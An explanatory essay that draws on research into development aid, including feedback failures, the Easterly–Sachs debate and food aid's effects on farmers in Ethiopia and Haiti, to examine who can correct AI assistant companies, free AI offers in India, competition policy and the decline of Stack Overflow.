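# What failures in development aid teach about AI systems that help people at scale

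## Why the people who receive aid have little say in it

Development aid is money, goods and expertise that governments and charities, mostly in richer countries, provide to people in poorer ones. Donor governments have kept joint statistics on it since 1960, and economists have argued for decades about why so much of it disappoints. Their work is relevant to AI assistants, the conversational programs such as ChatGPT that more than a billion people now use for advice on work, health, study and money. In both cases, a capable and well-funded organisation tries to help a very large number of people, most of whom had no part in designing the help.

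The members of the main donor group, a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That was 23.1 percent less than the year before, the steepest fall on record. Donors spent about $126 billion of the 2025 total through their own programmes and $48 billion through bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank. They spent about $23 billion of the total in their own countries on hosting refugees, which governments may count as aid.

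Any such arrangement has a payer who funds the help and can stop it, a helper who designs and delivers it, and a recipient whose life it should improve. In *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, Martens, Mummert and colleagues (2001) describe the long chain between payer and recipient. Taxpayers delegate to politicians, who instruct an aid agency, whose managers hire a contractor, who works with an official in the recipient country, who answers to that country's politicians and, indirectly, to its population. At every link, the party carrying out instructions knows more about what happened than the party giving them. It can therefore serve its own interests unnoticed, a temptation economists call moral hazard. Private companies have the same problem inside their own hierarchies, but they find out fairly quickly when they lose customers.

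### The missing correction

William Easterly (2006), in *How Will Greater Foreign Aid Help the Poor This Time?*, illustrates the point with a reader who buys a Harry Potter novel and finds the words upside down. The reader returns it to the shop, and a firm that refuses to replace faulty copies eventually goes out of business. Democracy puts a rougher version of this pressure on politicians, who can lose the next election if they run bad schools. Jakob Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, explains that elections work this way because households are both clients who use the school and citizens who vote, so those who know the school is bad can punish someone for it.

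Patients at a clinic funded by foreign aid see it every week, but they have no vote in the donor country, whose taxpayers fund the clinic and never see it. Martens and colleagues call this a broken information feedback loop, because recipients may observe how well the helper performs but cannot raise or cut its payment in response. They think a channel for recipients' opinions would only partly fix this, because people who pay nothing for a benefit are unlikely to judge it as a buyer would and may not want the same things as the donors.

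Svensson describes how this affects an agency's staff. In interviews at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, only 2 percent of staff thought promotion depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. Superiors can easily check spending, by contrast, and many of Sida's country departments paid out as much as 40 percent of the year's money in the last two months of the budget cycle. In Svensson's own data on 200 structural adjustment programmes, which lend money on condition that a government reforms its economy, the share of the money that donors released was unrelated to whether the government had reformed. Voters at home don't experience the results, so they depend on the news, where coverage varies with the type of disaster. One study Svensson cites estimated that a food shortage needs 40,000 times as many casualties as an earthquake to have the same chance of appearing on American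 network television.

The break in feedback does not hurt contractors and suppliers, who know what happened on the ground, are often voters in the donor country, and have contracts to protect. For these reasons, Martens and colleagues suspect that these businesses may be the real beneficiaries of some aid.

It is harder to say how far all this explains aid's failures. Martens and colleagues built models of incentives but left the testing to others, and Svensson concedes that the support comes mostly from anecdotes and case studies. The best case is a grant that Uganda's government paid to primary schools for their running costs, largely with donor money. Central ministry accounts showed regular payments, and the World Bank concluded from them that the programme benefited the poor. Researchers then visited 250 randomly chosen schools and found that an average of 13 percent of the grant had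 arrived between 1991 and 1995, and that most schools had received nothing. Local officials and politicians had taken the rest, which was easier because most parents had never heard of the grant.

When the findings came out, the government began printing the amounts and dates of its transfers in newspapers, so that head teachers and parents could complain when money went missing. By 2001 schools were receiving about 80 percent of what the government owed them. Svensson credits the newspaper campaign with a significant fraction of the gain. The donors had failed to look, but it was Ugandan officials who took the money from their own public, and the problem was reduced within Uganda without taxpayers in Europe or America learning anything about Ugandan schools. So the people who receive aid can sometimes correct failures themselves, if they have the facts they need to press whoever is responsible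 locally.

### Planners and searchers

Easterly, who spent 16 years at the World Bank before moving to New York University, used the feedback argument to distinguish two kinds of helper. A planner believes that experts already have the answer and that the task is to carry it out. A searcher assumes that nobody knows the answer in advance, tries things, and keeps what people turn out to want. In a passage from *The White Man's Burden* quoted in SEED-SCALE's *A Critique of Development Approaches*, Easterly writes that "Planners determine what to supply; Searchers find out what is in demand."

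Easterly's main example was the United Nations' plan for the Millennium Development Goals, a set of poverty targets for 2015. The plan listed 449 interventions and 54 indicators, and dozens of agencies and governments shared responsibility for them. Easterly complained that any one of them could blame another, or say it had been busy with a different goal. Meanwhile, half the babies with diarrhoea in Ghana, a country the World Bank counted as a success, were not getting a rehydration treatment that costs ten cents. He proposed independent evaluation, with funding tied to the results, and vouchers that poor people could spend at whichever agency served them best. The vouchers would directly address the broken feedback loop, because they would turn recipients into something like customers.

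This criticism was aimed mainly at Jeffrey Sachs, the economist who directed the UN Millennium Project from 2002 to 2006. Sachs replied that for many problems the search is over, because specialists know that vaccines, fertiliser, clean water and mosquito nets work. He said poor countries lack the money to buy them, and put the amount needed at around $75 billion a year for the poorest parts of Africa. He also objected to the label. In a published exchange with Easterly in *Letters*, he denied wanting central planners at the UN and wrote that poor countries themselves must manage the work, "starting in the villages".

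Mosquito nets are Sachs's strongest example because they expose a weakness in using the shop as a model for aid. Once roughly three-quarters of a community sleeps under insecticide-treated nets, malaria transmission drops for everyone, including people without nets. In *The Case for Aid*, Sachs argues that selling nets at a discount could never reach that level, because many of the poorest families had no cash income and those who scraped some together often bought cheaper nets that did not work. Purchases are a poor guide to what a family without money needs, and children may die while a helper waits for evidence of demand.

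Easterly accepted that aid can fix some specific problems, and had already said that it had probably helped reduce infant deaths. He doubted that the remaining steps were as obvious as Sachs claimed, because someone still has to get the nets to the villages and persuade people to use them. Easterly had written that 70 percent of the people who received free nets in a Zambian programme did not use them, and Sachs replied that the same study showed high rates of adoption. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) checked the study and found that the share of households with a treated net had risen from 28.9 to 85 percent. That is a large success in distribution, but it does not by itself answer Easterly's claim, which was about use.

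There is also a case for not choosing between Sachs and Easterly. In *Why Doesn't Aid Work?*, Easterly held up as a model Mexico's PROGRESA, which paid mothers who kept their children in school and took them to clinics. The government tested the program by comparing 253 randomly selected villages with 253 others, and illness among the children fell by 23 percent. Yet a deputy finance minister designed PROGRESA, so it was a plan, though one he was willing to see fail. Branko Milanovic, an economist at the World Bank, objected in his reply to the essay that searchers need governments to build their roads and vaccinate their children, and that a panel of expert evaluators is one more group of comfortable outsiders deciding what is best for the poor. Sachs seems to be right about needs that vary little from place to place and have a tested remedy. The more a remedy depends on local habits, soils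 or prices, the more Easterly's questions matter.

### How an AI assistant comes to help as it does

A company builds an AI assistant in stages. It starts with a model, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and a huge collection of text from books, websites and computer code. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each error, training adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely. The resulting model has learned a great deal of what people have written and can continue almost any document, but it does not consistently answer questions helpfully.

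The assistant's helpfulness comes largely from ratings. The company shows people two or more answers to the same question and asks which is better. Engineers use these judgements to train a second model that predicts how a person would rate a new answer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. The company also writes rules about such things as which requests to refuse and how to handle a medical question, and trains the assistant to follow them, often using another AI model to grade the results. It then releases the same few models to everyone, though subscribers may get a stronger version, and a business or ministry that builds on the model can add its own instructions.

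In Easterly's terms, AI assistants mix planning and searching. A planner prescribes one remedy for a whole region, while an assistant answers a particular person's question in that person's language and will try again if the answer doesn't help. Each conversation therefore involves some searching, but the design of the assistant does not. The company's staff decide what counts as a good answer, and paid raters stand in for the public. Users' own ratings are a form of consultation, but the company decides what to do with them.

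### Three kinds of user

Whether anyone can correct the company depends a good deal on who pays it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's sources of income as consumer subscriptions, business contracts, fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that over 100 million of ChatGPT's about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in twelve, were paying subscribers in December 2026.

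A subscriber is close to being Easterly's customer. Someone who finds the assistant useless can cancel and pay a competitor instead, and the company will notice if enough people do so. Subscribers aren't asked to approve the rules, but book buyers aren't asked to edit novels either. The aid comparison is therefore weakest for subscribers, with two reservations. First, the 100 million include people on business plans, who use what their employer chose and paid for. Second, customers can only reject a product for faults they can see. Upside-down printing is obvious, but a confident, mistaken answer about a drug dose may look exactly like a correct one. Aid recipients typically have the opposite problem, because they can see the failure but cannot withhold payment.

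Users of a free service have less leverage because advertisers, paying subscribers and investors cover the cost. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States, it showed them to people on the free and cheapest plans but not to those on more expensive ones. OpenAI says that advertising does not influence the assistant's answers and that advertisers cannot read private conversations. Still, advertisers are somewhat like the contractors in aid, because they have a commercial relationship with the helper that ordinary recipients lack. Free users can leave, and an audience that leaves is worth nothing to an advertiser, but the threat matters more from some users than from others. India and Brazil are among ChatGPT's largest markets, yet The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* cites a report that most non-paying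 users are not worth much to advertisers.

Some people never choose the assistant that advises them. A ministry, charity or foreign donor selects a model, pays for it and sends its advice to farmers or patients, perhaps as a recorded voice on a basic phone. The International Growth Centre's *AI needs to focus on the systems that drive development* makes the hopeful case that AI could bring forecasts and warnings to millions of smallholders at very little cost, since many now decide when to plant and whether to sell with almost no guidance. It also notes that cars and aircraft report their own faults but public programmes mostly do not, so officials discover a malfunction long after the damage, if ever. It adds that governments that ignore who controls the model risk becoming dependent on the software they import.

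Such a farmer is again at the end of an aid chain, which now includes a technology company. She can ignore the advice, but the company loses no money when she does, and the official who signed the contract may never find out. Where consultation happens, it tends to include officials but not the people the aid is meant to help. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach* describes a careful project with the Philippines' Department of Education that uses machine learning to predict which pupils are likely to drop out. The organisation develops the system jointly with the department, which will own it, while the pupils neither pay for the predictions nor ask for them.

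*Lessons from the frontier of AI in international development*, a review of AI pilots by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), reports that organisations were piloting more than 80 mobile-phone health applications in Uganda in 2008. None reached national scale or shared data with the others, and by 2012 the government had halted the pilots until it could set common standards. The government took several years to act, and patients had no equivalent of cancelling a subscription to force a change sooner.

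The farmer may still get good advice. A helper with good intentions, skilled staff and a sound product can achieve a lot, and Sachs's nets are evidence of this. But people with all three have also done serious harm. Aid's long record contains enough of both outcomes to examine what goes wrong when a capable helper pursues the good of people it barely consults.

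## Food aid and local farmers in Ethiopia and Haiti

Under a 1954 law, the United States shipped surplus crops to poor countries, partly to feed people and partly to build future markets for its own farmers. In 1960 the American economist Theodore Schultz raised the concern that these crops would compete with what local farmers had to sell. If he was right, food aid could leave a country less able to feed itself. The donor might not notice, because the farmers who lost income were often not the people receiving the food. The argument applies to anything given away, including free AI services, but economists have mostly tested it on grain.

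### How free grain can shrink a harvest

*Does food aid really have disincentive effects?* (Abdulai, Barrett and Hoddinott, 2005) explains why food aid might reduce local food production, which economists call a disincentive effect, before testing whether it does. The argument is that people who receive free food eat more than before, but the increase is smaller than the amount they receive because the aid replaces some food they would have bought. Supply therefore rises more than demand, and the price falls. Farmers who expect low prices have less reason to pay for better seed or tools, and traders have less reason to build storage. The next harvest is smaller, so the country seems to need more food from abroad.

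In an imaginary district, wheat costs $200 a tonne. At a price of P dollars, households buy 1,400 − 2P tonnes a year and farmers grow 600 + 2P, so at $200 farmers grow 1,000 tonnes and households buy all of it. An aid agency then delivers 200 tonnes, all of which ends up on the market. The harvest is already in, so there are 1,200 tonnes to sell, and households will buy that much only if the price drops to $100. If the same delivery comes every year, farmers plant less and the price settles at $150, with farmers growing 900 tonnes and households eating 1,100. The 200 tonnes of aid add only 100 tonnes to what people eat each year, and farmers' annual sales fall from $200,000 to $135,000.

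Now suppose the agency stops sending food. With only 900 tonnes for sale, the price jumps to $250. To a visiting official, the poor harvest and expensive food look like good reasons to send more aid, but the higher price also gives farmers a reason to plant wheat. The district would probably recover within a few seasons, unless the aid resumed too soon or farmers had already sold the oxen they needed.

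The result depends heavily on who receives the food. If the recipients are so poor that they would have bought only 60 of the 200 tonnes, and they eat all of the aid themselves, the price settles at $185 and farmers still grow 970 tonnes. The result also depends on how isolated the district is. If merchants can trade wheat with the rest of the world at about $200, they will carry the surplus elsewhere, and the local price will barely move. In a country that already imports food, merchants may simply import less, so foreign exporters bear some of the loss. *Food Aid's Intended and Unintended Consequences* (Barrett, 2006) cites an estimate that each kilogram of food aid displaces about 0.3 kilograms of commercial imports.

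Barrett, who surveyed the evidence for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, adds timing to these conditions. Food that arrives in the lean months before a harvest mostly feeds people who have run out, while food that arrives late competes with the new crop. In 2000, badly timed sorghum aid meant for Ethiopia crossed the border into southern Somalia and contributed to a collapse in the prices farmers received there. In Mozambique, large deliveries of yellow maize lowered the prices of both yellow and white maize. The harm that Schultz predicted has happened in some places, but these cases don't show how common it is.

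### Testing the argument in Ethiopia

If free grain discourages farmers, the effect should show up in Ethiopia, because the country has received so much of it. Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann (2014) report in *Does Food Aid Disrupt Local Food Market?* that over two decades food aid amounted to about a tenth of what the country grew. For wheat, the main aid crop, the figure was 40 percent from 1994 onwards, and in 2000 and 2003 donors sent as much wheat as Ethiopian farmers harvested.

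In surveys of Ethiopian households from 1994 and 1995, those that received food aid worked much less than others, invested much less in their farms and shared much less labour with their neighbours. Abdulai and colleagues found that these differences disappeared when they accounted for each household's size, location and land, and for the age, sex and education of its head. Food aid does not go to households at random. Some programmes choose people because they are too ill to work, in which case the lack of work explains the aid.

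Abdulai and colleagues found a similar confusion in figures for the whole of sub-Saharan Africa. Food production per person fell steeply between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while food aid rose nearly fivefold, and some observers concluded that the aid had caused the decline. But droughts both ruin harvests and bring in aid. After adding statistical controls, Abdulai and colleagues found that food aid may even have raised production in the short term. One possible reason is that a family with enough to eat can spend its cash on the farm. *The Impact of Safety Nets on Technology Adoption* (Alem and Broussard, 2016) found that Ethiopia's food-for-work programme, which paid people in food for labour on public projects, led more households to use fertiliser. Households with more livestock appeared to benefit most.

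These findings are also evidence against the popular belief that food aid makes people lazy, which Barrett calls misguided. Deliveries are usually too small and too irregular for anyone to live on, and most households don't know how officials choose recipients or decide how much each should get. Because people can't count on the food, it is also poor insurance against a bad year.

But comparing aided and unaided households cannot settle Schultz's question, because a fall in the market price would hurt farmers in both groups. Abdulai and colleagues accept that farmers who receive no aid could still suffer, although their Africa-wide results suggest that the effect is not generally large. Economists therefore had to study prices and who gains or loses when they change.

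James Levinsohn and Margaret McMillan used two national surveys covering about 16,500 Ethiopian households to identify which were net buyers of wheat, meaning they bought more than they sold, and which were net sellers. Only 12 percent of rural households earned anything from wheat, according to *Does International Food Aid Harm the Poor?* (2005), a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that first published the study. About 85 percent of the poorest households were net buyers, so cheaper wheat would help them.

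Levinsohn and McMillan also estimated that without food aid, wheat would have cost $295 a tonne in 1999 instead of $193. At the higher price, the average household that ate wheat would have been $37 a year worse off, and the average household that sold it would have been $157 better off. Ethiopia's poverty line was about $132 a year. By these estimates, food aid modestly benefited many poor people but cost a much smaller number of farmers a large sum.

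Their count of buyers and sellers is more reliable than their price estimate. According to Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann, McMillan herself and another economist later found no apparent relationship between food aid and the prices farmers received, and argued that the earlier estimate relied on unrealistic assumptions.

In *Food aid, food prices and producer disincentives in Ethiopia*, Tadesse and Shively (2009) analysed monthly prices for three commodities in three markets between 1996 and 2006. They found that larger aid shipments in one year lowered prices in the next, though only for internationally traded crops. Aid worth less than 10 percent of domestic production seemed harmless, while larger amounts showed signs of disrupting local markets. Food aid to Ethiopia has ranged from 5 to 18 percent of its cereal harvest, so it has been both below and above that level. The data were limited,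 because Tadesse and Shively had only annual figures for aid and had to estimate how much arrived each month.

Shively later returned to the question with much better data in *Food aid, cash transfers and producer prices in Ethiopia* (Arega and Shively, 2019), which used monthly records of food and cash deliveries in 37 zones from 2007 to 2010. At first, emergency food aid seemed to push down the prices of teff (Ethiopia's traditional staple grain), wheat and maize. Nearly all of this effect disappeared after adjusting for rainfall, harvests and the time of year, leaving only a weak link between emergency aid and the price of teff a month later.

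Food aid in 2009 equaled 18 percent of the country's combined harvest of those grains, well above the level at which Tadesse and Shively had seen signs of harm, so the amount of aid is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Arega and Shively point to a change in how Ethiopia distributed it. In the mid-2000s, the government and donors introduced the Productive Safety Net Programme, which gives regular food or cash to households that are short of food year after year. Communities help choose the recipients, and any work they do in return takes place outside the main farming season.

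Their study could have missed a fall in price caused by the aid, because aid tends to arrive where harvests have failed and food is becoming expensive. This bias is hard to remove, but Arega and Shively adjusted for rainfall and production and think that what remains is small. They also note that averages for a whole zone may miss what happened in a particular district.

Some farmers do seem to have changed what they grew. Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann used a survey that followed about 1,500 households in 18 villages between 1994 and 2009, so they could account for lasting differences between households that did and didn't receive aid. On average, food aid made a household about 3 percent less likely to grow wheat, but households that kept growing it produced as much as before. Schultz's effect may well exist in Ethiopia, but it is small for a country that received so much free grain.

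### Rice in Haiti

Haiti looks like a much clearer case of harm. In March 2010, two months after an earthquake devastated the capital, Bill Clinton apologised to a US Senate committee for his part in the decline of Haitian rice farming. As president in the 1990s, he had pressed Haiti to cut its tariffs on imported rice. The policy "may have been good for some of my farmers in Arkansas", he said, but it had been a mistake, and he had to live with Haiti's lost capacity to grow rice for its people. Democracy Now!'s *We Made a Devil's Bargain* also includes his later explanation that rich countries had believed cheap food from abroad would let poor ones skip agricultural development and go straight to industry. This was a plan in Easterly's sense, made by people who would not have to bear its consequences.

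*Haiti's U.S. Rice Imports* (Cochrane, Childs and Rosen, 2016), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives figures for Haiti's rice imports before and after the government loosened its trade restrictions. Before 1986, Haitians ate little rice and grew nearly all of it themselves. That year the government lifted its limits on the quantity of imports and set a tariff of 50 percent. Imports rose from 7,000 tonnes in 1985 to 25,000 in 1986, and had passed 140,000 by 1994. In 1995 the government cut the tariff to 3 percent, and imports jumped to 207,000 tonnes. Imports now make up at least 80 percent of the rice Haitians eat.

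Reliable data are scarce, but in broad terms Haiti's rice production stayed roughly flat while consumption grew almost fivefold. Farmers produced an average of about 114,000 tonnes a year in the decade to 2015, only some 10,000 tonnes less than in the 1980s. They gained nothing from the growth in consumption. Customers greatly prefer the best Haitian varieties, but the most popular American rice costs about 60 percent as much.

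Cheap imports are only part of what holds Haitian rice farmers back. They also lack affordable credit and good seed, and many have tiny plots or uncertain rights to land and water. Their irrigation canals are in disrepair, and officials who needed 100 million gourdes to fix a stretch of them got 1.2 million from the national budget. Rice yields averaged 1.83 tonnes per hectare in the decade to 2015, compared with 4.85 in the Dominican Republic, on the same island. In a project funded by Taiwan, 4,000 Haitian farmers facing the same cheap imports raised their yields to 3.5 tonnes with better seed, training and other support. The project's funding lapsed for a time in 2014, and production in the south of the country fell.

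The imports' role in these other problems is harder to establish. Haitian yields more than doubled between 1960 and the mid-1980s, then stopped rising at about the time the market opened. Low prices may have made farmers, lenders and the government less willing to invest in rice farming. Abdulai and colleagues describe the effect of food aid on governments' support for farming as an open question, and the effect of cheap imports on that support in Haiti is also unresolved. The Department of Agriculture's figures are consistent with serious harm from the tariff cuts, but also with Haiti having neglected its canals for unrelated reasons.

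Food aid had a much smaller role. US subsidies helped American growers sell cheaply, but almost all the American rice that reached Haiti was sold commercially. Even in the 2010 emergency, when food aid was about four times its normal level by value, the United States sent 90,000 tonnes of crops, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. Haiti was importing 26,000 tonnes of rice every month. The aid could still do harm. In April 2010 the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran much of the relief effort, warned that large volumes would eventually lower prices and discourage local production. Chavannes Jean-Baptiste, the head of a Haitian farmers' collective, complained that the country received too much food from abroad when there was food to buy locally.

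American farmers had a say in these policies that Haitian farmers lacked. In 1986, the year Haiti first opened its market, Congress passed the Bumpers Amendment, which bars the US government from helping foreign farmers grow more of a crop that would compete with American exports. Jean-Baptiste and other critics blame the amendment for USAID favouring projects in mangoes, cacao and coffee over those in rice and maize, although one large American programme included some rice growers.

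Haitian consumers benefited from the imports. The supply of rice rose from 13 kilograms per person in 1985 to 48 in 2011, and the total supply of calories per person rose by 11 percent. As in Ethiopia, cheaper food helped people who bought more than they grew. But relying on imports also exposed them to changes in the exchange rate. When Haiti's currency fell sharply in the summer of 2015, rice became more expensive in local markets even though its price in dollars had hardly changed. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that a 15 percent rise in Haitian rice yields would make hunger less severe but would barely reduce imports.

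### Local purchase, cash and better timing

Aid agencies can check for Schultz's problem in advance. Since 1977, American agencies that want to sell donated food in a recipient country have had to show that it won't substantially discourage local farmers. Barrett describes many of these analyses as well done but others as superficial and self-serving, a predictable problem when an agency has to assess a project it wants to run.

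Donors can also buy food in or near the country that needs it. This pushes prices up instead of down, because the donor adds to demand rather than supply, so different people lose. Barrett sorts households by whether they receive the food aid and whether they mostly buy or sell food.

| Household | Donor ships food in, so prices tend to fall | Donor buys food locally, so prices tend to rise |
|---|---|---|
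| Receives aid, mostly buys food | Gains | Gains from the food, loses from the price |
| Receives aid, mostly sells food | Gains from the food, loses from the price | Gains |
| No aid, mostly buys food | Gains | Loses |
| No aid, mostly sells food | Loses | Gains |

The main worry with local purchase is that it could raise prices for poor families who receive no aid and have to buy their food. Teevrat Garg and colleagues examined local purchases in seven countries and found no statistically significant effect on the level or stability of prices. Arega and Shively caution that these were small, short pilot projects, and that a donor buying on a large scale in an isolated market might affect prices more. The Ethiopian government apparently shared this concern, because it stopped donors from buying grain locally during the price spikes of 2007 to 2010. The cost of buying locally also varies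 by place. American government auditors concluded in 2009 that buying food in Latin America would cost about the same as shipping it from the United States, but that Haiti would be the most expensive of the 15 countries they studied.

Cash is easier to deliver than grain and lets recipients decide what they need. It can also raise prices. Arega and Shively's estimates imply that the average payment in Ethiopia raised the price of teff by about 1 percent in the short run. Another study of the Ethiopian programme found that food, or a mixture of food and cash, did more than cash alone for households' incomes, livestock and food security. Cash also doesn't necessarily reach local farmers. After the earthquake, Haitians received $47 million in cash and vouchers to spend in local markets, where many of the staple foods were imported and cheaper than Haitian ones.

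The argument for timing food aid better is strong, and some cases support it. When Liberian refugees in Sierra Leone sold part of their food aid during the hungry season of 1990–91, prices fell just as poor local families were struggling to buy food. In northern Kenya, food that arrived in the lean season helped farmers afford seed, fertiliser and hired labour. But Arega and Shively found no clear difference between seasons in how aid affected prices. This may be because the Ethiopian programme already timed its deliveries well, leaving few badly timed ones to compare.

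One argument for continuing to ship food from donor countries is political. Abdulai and colleagues point out that governments may give food partly because their own farmers profit from it. If those farmers lost the business, they might stop supporting aid, and poor countries might receive less help in total even if each dollar bought more.

Donated food can help local producers if the helper plans for it. From 1970, India sold skimmed milk powder and butter oil from the European Community's surplus and used the money to connect its own dairy farmers with buyers in Delhi, Mumbai, Calcutta and Madras. The programme, Operation Flood, later also drew on funds from the World Bank and the Indian government, so its growth was not due to the donated milk alone. By 1985 it had grown to 43,000 village cooperatives with 4.25 million milk producers, supplying more than 290 towns and cities.

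## Free AI services, local suppliers and shared knowledge

On 4 November 2025, OpenAI began giving people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a subscription that normally costs 399 rupees ($4 to $5) a month. Google and the AI search company Perplexity made similar offers through Jio and Airtel, the country's two largest phone networks. These offers could hurt Indian AI developers in the way Schultz feared free grain would hurt farmers. Free AI help may also affect the questions and answers that people post online, which nobody sells and anyone can learn from.

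### Free subscriptions in India

Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* and Analytics India Magazine's *The Heavy Price of Free AI in India* give the terms of the three offers.

| Offer | Who could have it | Free period | Usual price or stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Go | Users in India | 12 months | ₹399 a month |
| Google AI Pro, through Jio | Customers with unlimited 5G plans, starting with those aged 18 to 25 | 18 months | About ₹35,100 in total |
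| Perplexity Pro, through Airtel | Airtel customers | 12 months | About ₹17,000 in total |

Jio had over 500 million users in late 2025, though not all had a qualifying plan. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Perplexity Premium Plans Go Free In India*, India became the largest market by daily users for both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. After the Airtel offer, India's share of Perplexity's daily users worldwide rose from 7 percent to more than a third. But many people who get an assistant with their phone plan seem to use it only occasionally. In November 2025, 46 percent of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened the app daily, compared with 20 percent for Perplexity and 14 percent for Gemini.

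Analysts who spoke to Outlook Business expect the companies to spend the free period learning how Indians use AI and adapting their products to Indian languages, then make money later. Jio used a similar strategy in 2016, when it entered the phone market with free calls and several months of free data.

The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026, as Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) warned. The plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels. OpenAI has reportedly offered three months at ₹99 a month to some users who try to cancel. The discount may appear after users complain about the price and name Gemini as their alternative, according to Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (2026). OpenAI is also bringing advertisements to India, on both Go and the basic free version, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run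 ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. Google's offer lasts longer, so its subscribers won't face the same choice until 2027. OpenAI is limited in how much it can charge for Go because users can cancel and return to the basic version.

### The complaint from Indian developers

The Indian company Sarvam AI has spent $25–30 million building models for Indian languages, while its foreign competitors have invested tens of billions. Vivek Raghavan, one of its co-founders, told Business Today (2026) that anyone can use those competitors' best models for free, and that a startup such as Sarvam therefore struggles to win customers. Elsewhere in business, he argued, people would call this dumping, a trade term for selling abroad at unfairly low prices.

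Rishi Bal runs BharatGen, a government-backed group that released a model covering 22 Indian languages in February 2026. Interviewed in *‘Price dumping of AI into India’* (Padmanabhan, 2026), he compared India's position to "exporting cotton and importing textile", because Indians' conversations with ChatGPT help improve a foreign model that they will later pay for. But he also accepted that cheap AI makes people more productive in the short term, which he said makes this a hard conversation.

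Most Indian AI companies don't build their own models. About two-thirds of Indian AI startups develop applications, while only 3 percent develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that applications run on. These figures come from a Competition Commission of India study cited by Abhineet Nayyar of the Indian organisation IT for Change. Like the Ethiopian households that bought more wheat than they sold, most of these companies would gain from lower prices for what they buy.

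The comparison is imperfect because a free chatbot can also compete with an application. A startup might build a homework tutor on a cheap foreign model, then find that its intended customers already have Gemini through Jio. Indian founders disagree about how serious this is. Ankush Sabharwal, the head of CoRover.ai, told Analytics India Magazine that he expected some short-term effects, mainly as startups worked out who their competitors and possible partners were. Ashutosh Singh of RevRag.AI worried more about depending on Western companies, and pointed out that China had developed and adopted its own models.

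The free subscriptions cannot explain why so few Indian companies build foundation models, because the commission published its study a month before ChatGPT Go became free. The basic version of ChatGPT, however, had by then been free for almost three years. Nayyar blames the enormous cost of data, computing power and energy, and the dominance of a few suppliers. Haiti's producers likewise had serious problems, such as neglected canals, before cheap imports added to them.

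None of the people making or supporting the complaint cites a measurement of the customers or revenue that Indian companies lost because of the free offers. In the commission's survey of AI startups, 22 percent mentioned the possibility of predatory pricing, according to Rediff's *CCI Market Study*. Larger shares mentioned collusion and price discrimination. The survey recorded what startups thought AI might make possible, not sales they had lost. Google's offer went first to Jio customers aged 18 to 25, so researchers with the right data could look for lost sales by checking whether Indian AI companies lost more customers aged 25 than customers aged 26.

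### What India's competition authority has said

The commission published its study on 6 October 2025, 18 months after starting it, according to Economic Laws Practice's *CCI publishes a market study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* (2025). It proposed that AI companies audit themselves and voluntarily become more transparent, and it favoured acting only once someone has proved harm. Nayyar thinks this would be too late, because by the time a regulator finishes investigating, a company that loses money to attract users could already have made it hard for them to leave. He prefers rules that bind dominant companies in advance, such as those in a draft law the government has not yet introduced in Parliament.

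An earlier case suggests how the commission might treat the free subscriptions. When Jio launched with free calls and data, its rival Bharti Airtel, which now gives away Perplexity, accused it of predatory pricing. The commission rejected the complaint. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by Competition Policy International, that a free service raises concerns only if a dominant company provides it to exclude competitors, and Jio was a new entrant, not a dominant company. Anyone who brought a complaint against OpenAI or Google would have to prove both dominance and intent, which would be difficult while several large companies are competing to give away similar products.

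Ravneet Kaur, who chairs the commission, said in March 2026 that it was preparing a plan to deal with anti-competitive practices in AI, according to Informist's *CCI head says preparing plan to curb anti-competitive practices in AI space* (2026). In September she named several risks, including tying, in which a company requires customers who want one product to take another as well, according to Rediff's *Competition Commission Of India Warns Against AI-Driven Anti-Competitive Practices* (2026). Deals with phone networks raise a related issue, because the network decides which assistant comes with the phone plan.

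Raghavan wants the government to become a "buyer of first resort" for Indian models, particularly in public services. Like buying food aid from local farmers, this would give local suppliers more customers, and it wouldn't take free AI away from anyone. But an official would then choose the assistant for the people who use those services, and those people would lose out if it was worse than one they could get for free.

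### What has happened to Stack Overflow

Since 2008, programmers have asked and answered each other's questions on Stack Overflow, a website that keeps the answers for anyone to read. AI companies used this material to train the models that now answer many of the same questions privately. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared Stack Overflow with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. They estimated that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kallel and El Louadi add that the decline has continued.

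*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 to find out which ones disappeared. An AI system sorted a random sample of 54,600, all about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release. Intermediate questions fell from 53 to 35 percent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent.

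The topics that had been most common, such as loops, text matching, the numerical library NumPy and programs that collect data from web pages, also became relatively less common. Rarer topics, including software testing and tools for very large datasets, gained. Han and colleagues found no similar change between 2019 and 2022. They explain the shift by arguing that AI models do best on subjects with many training examples, so programmers no longer need to ask other people about those subjects.

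They also conclude that the decline in easy questions was concentrated in common topics, but their figures support this less well. After ChatGPT's release, the trend in the share of basic questions worsened by nearly the same amount for the most common subject tags (0.13 percentage points a week) as for the rarest (0.11). Only the result for common tags was statistically significant, probably because the rarest tags appear on so few questions.

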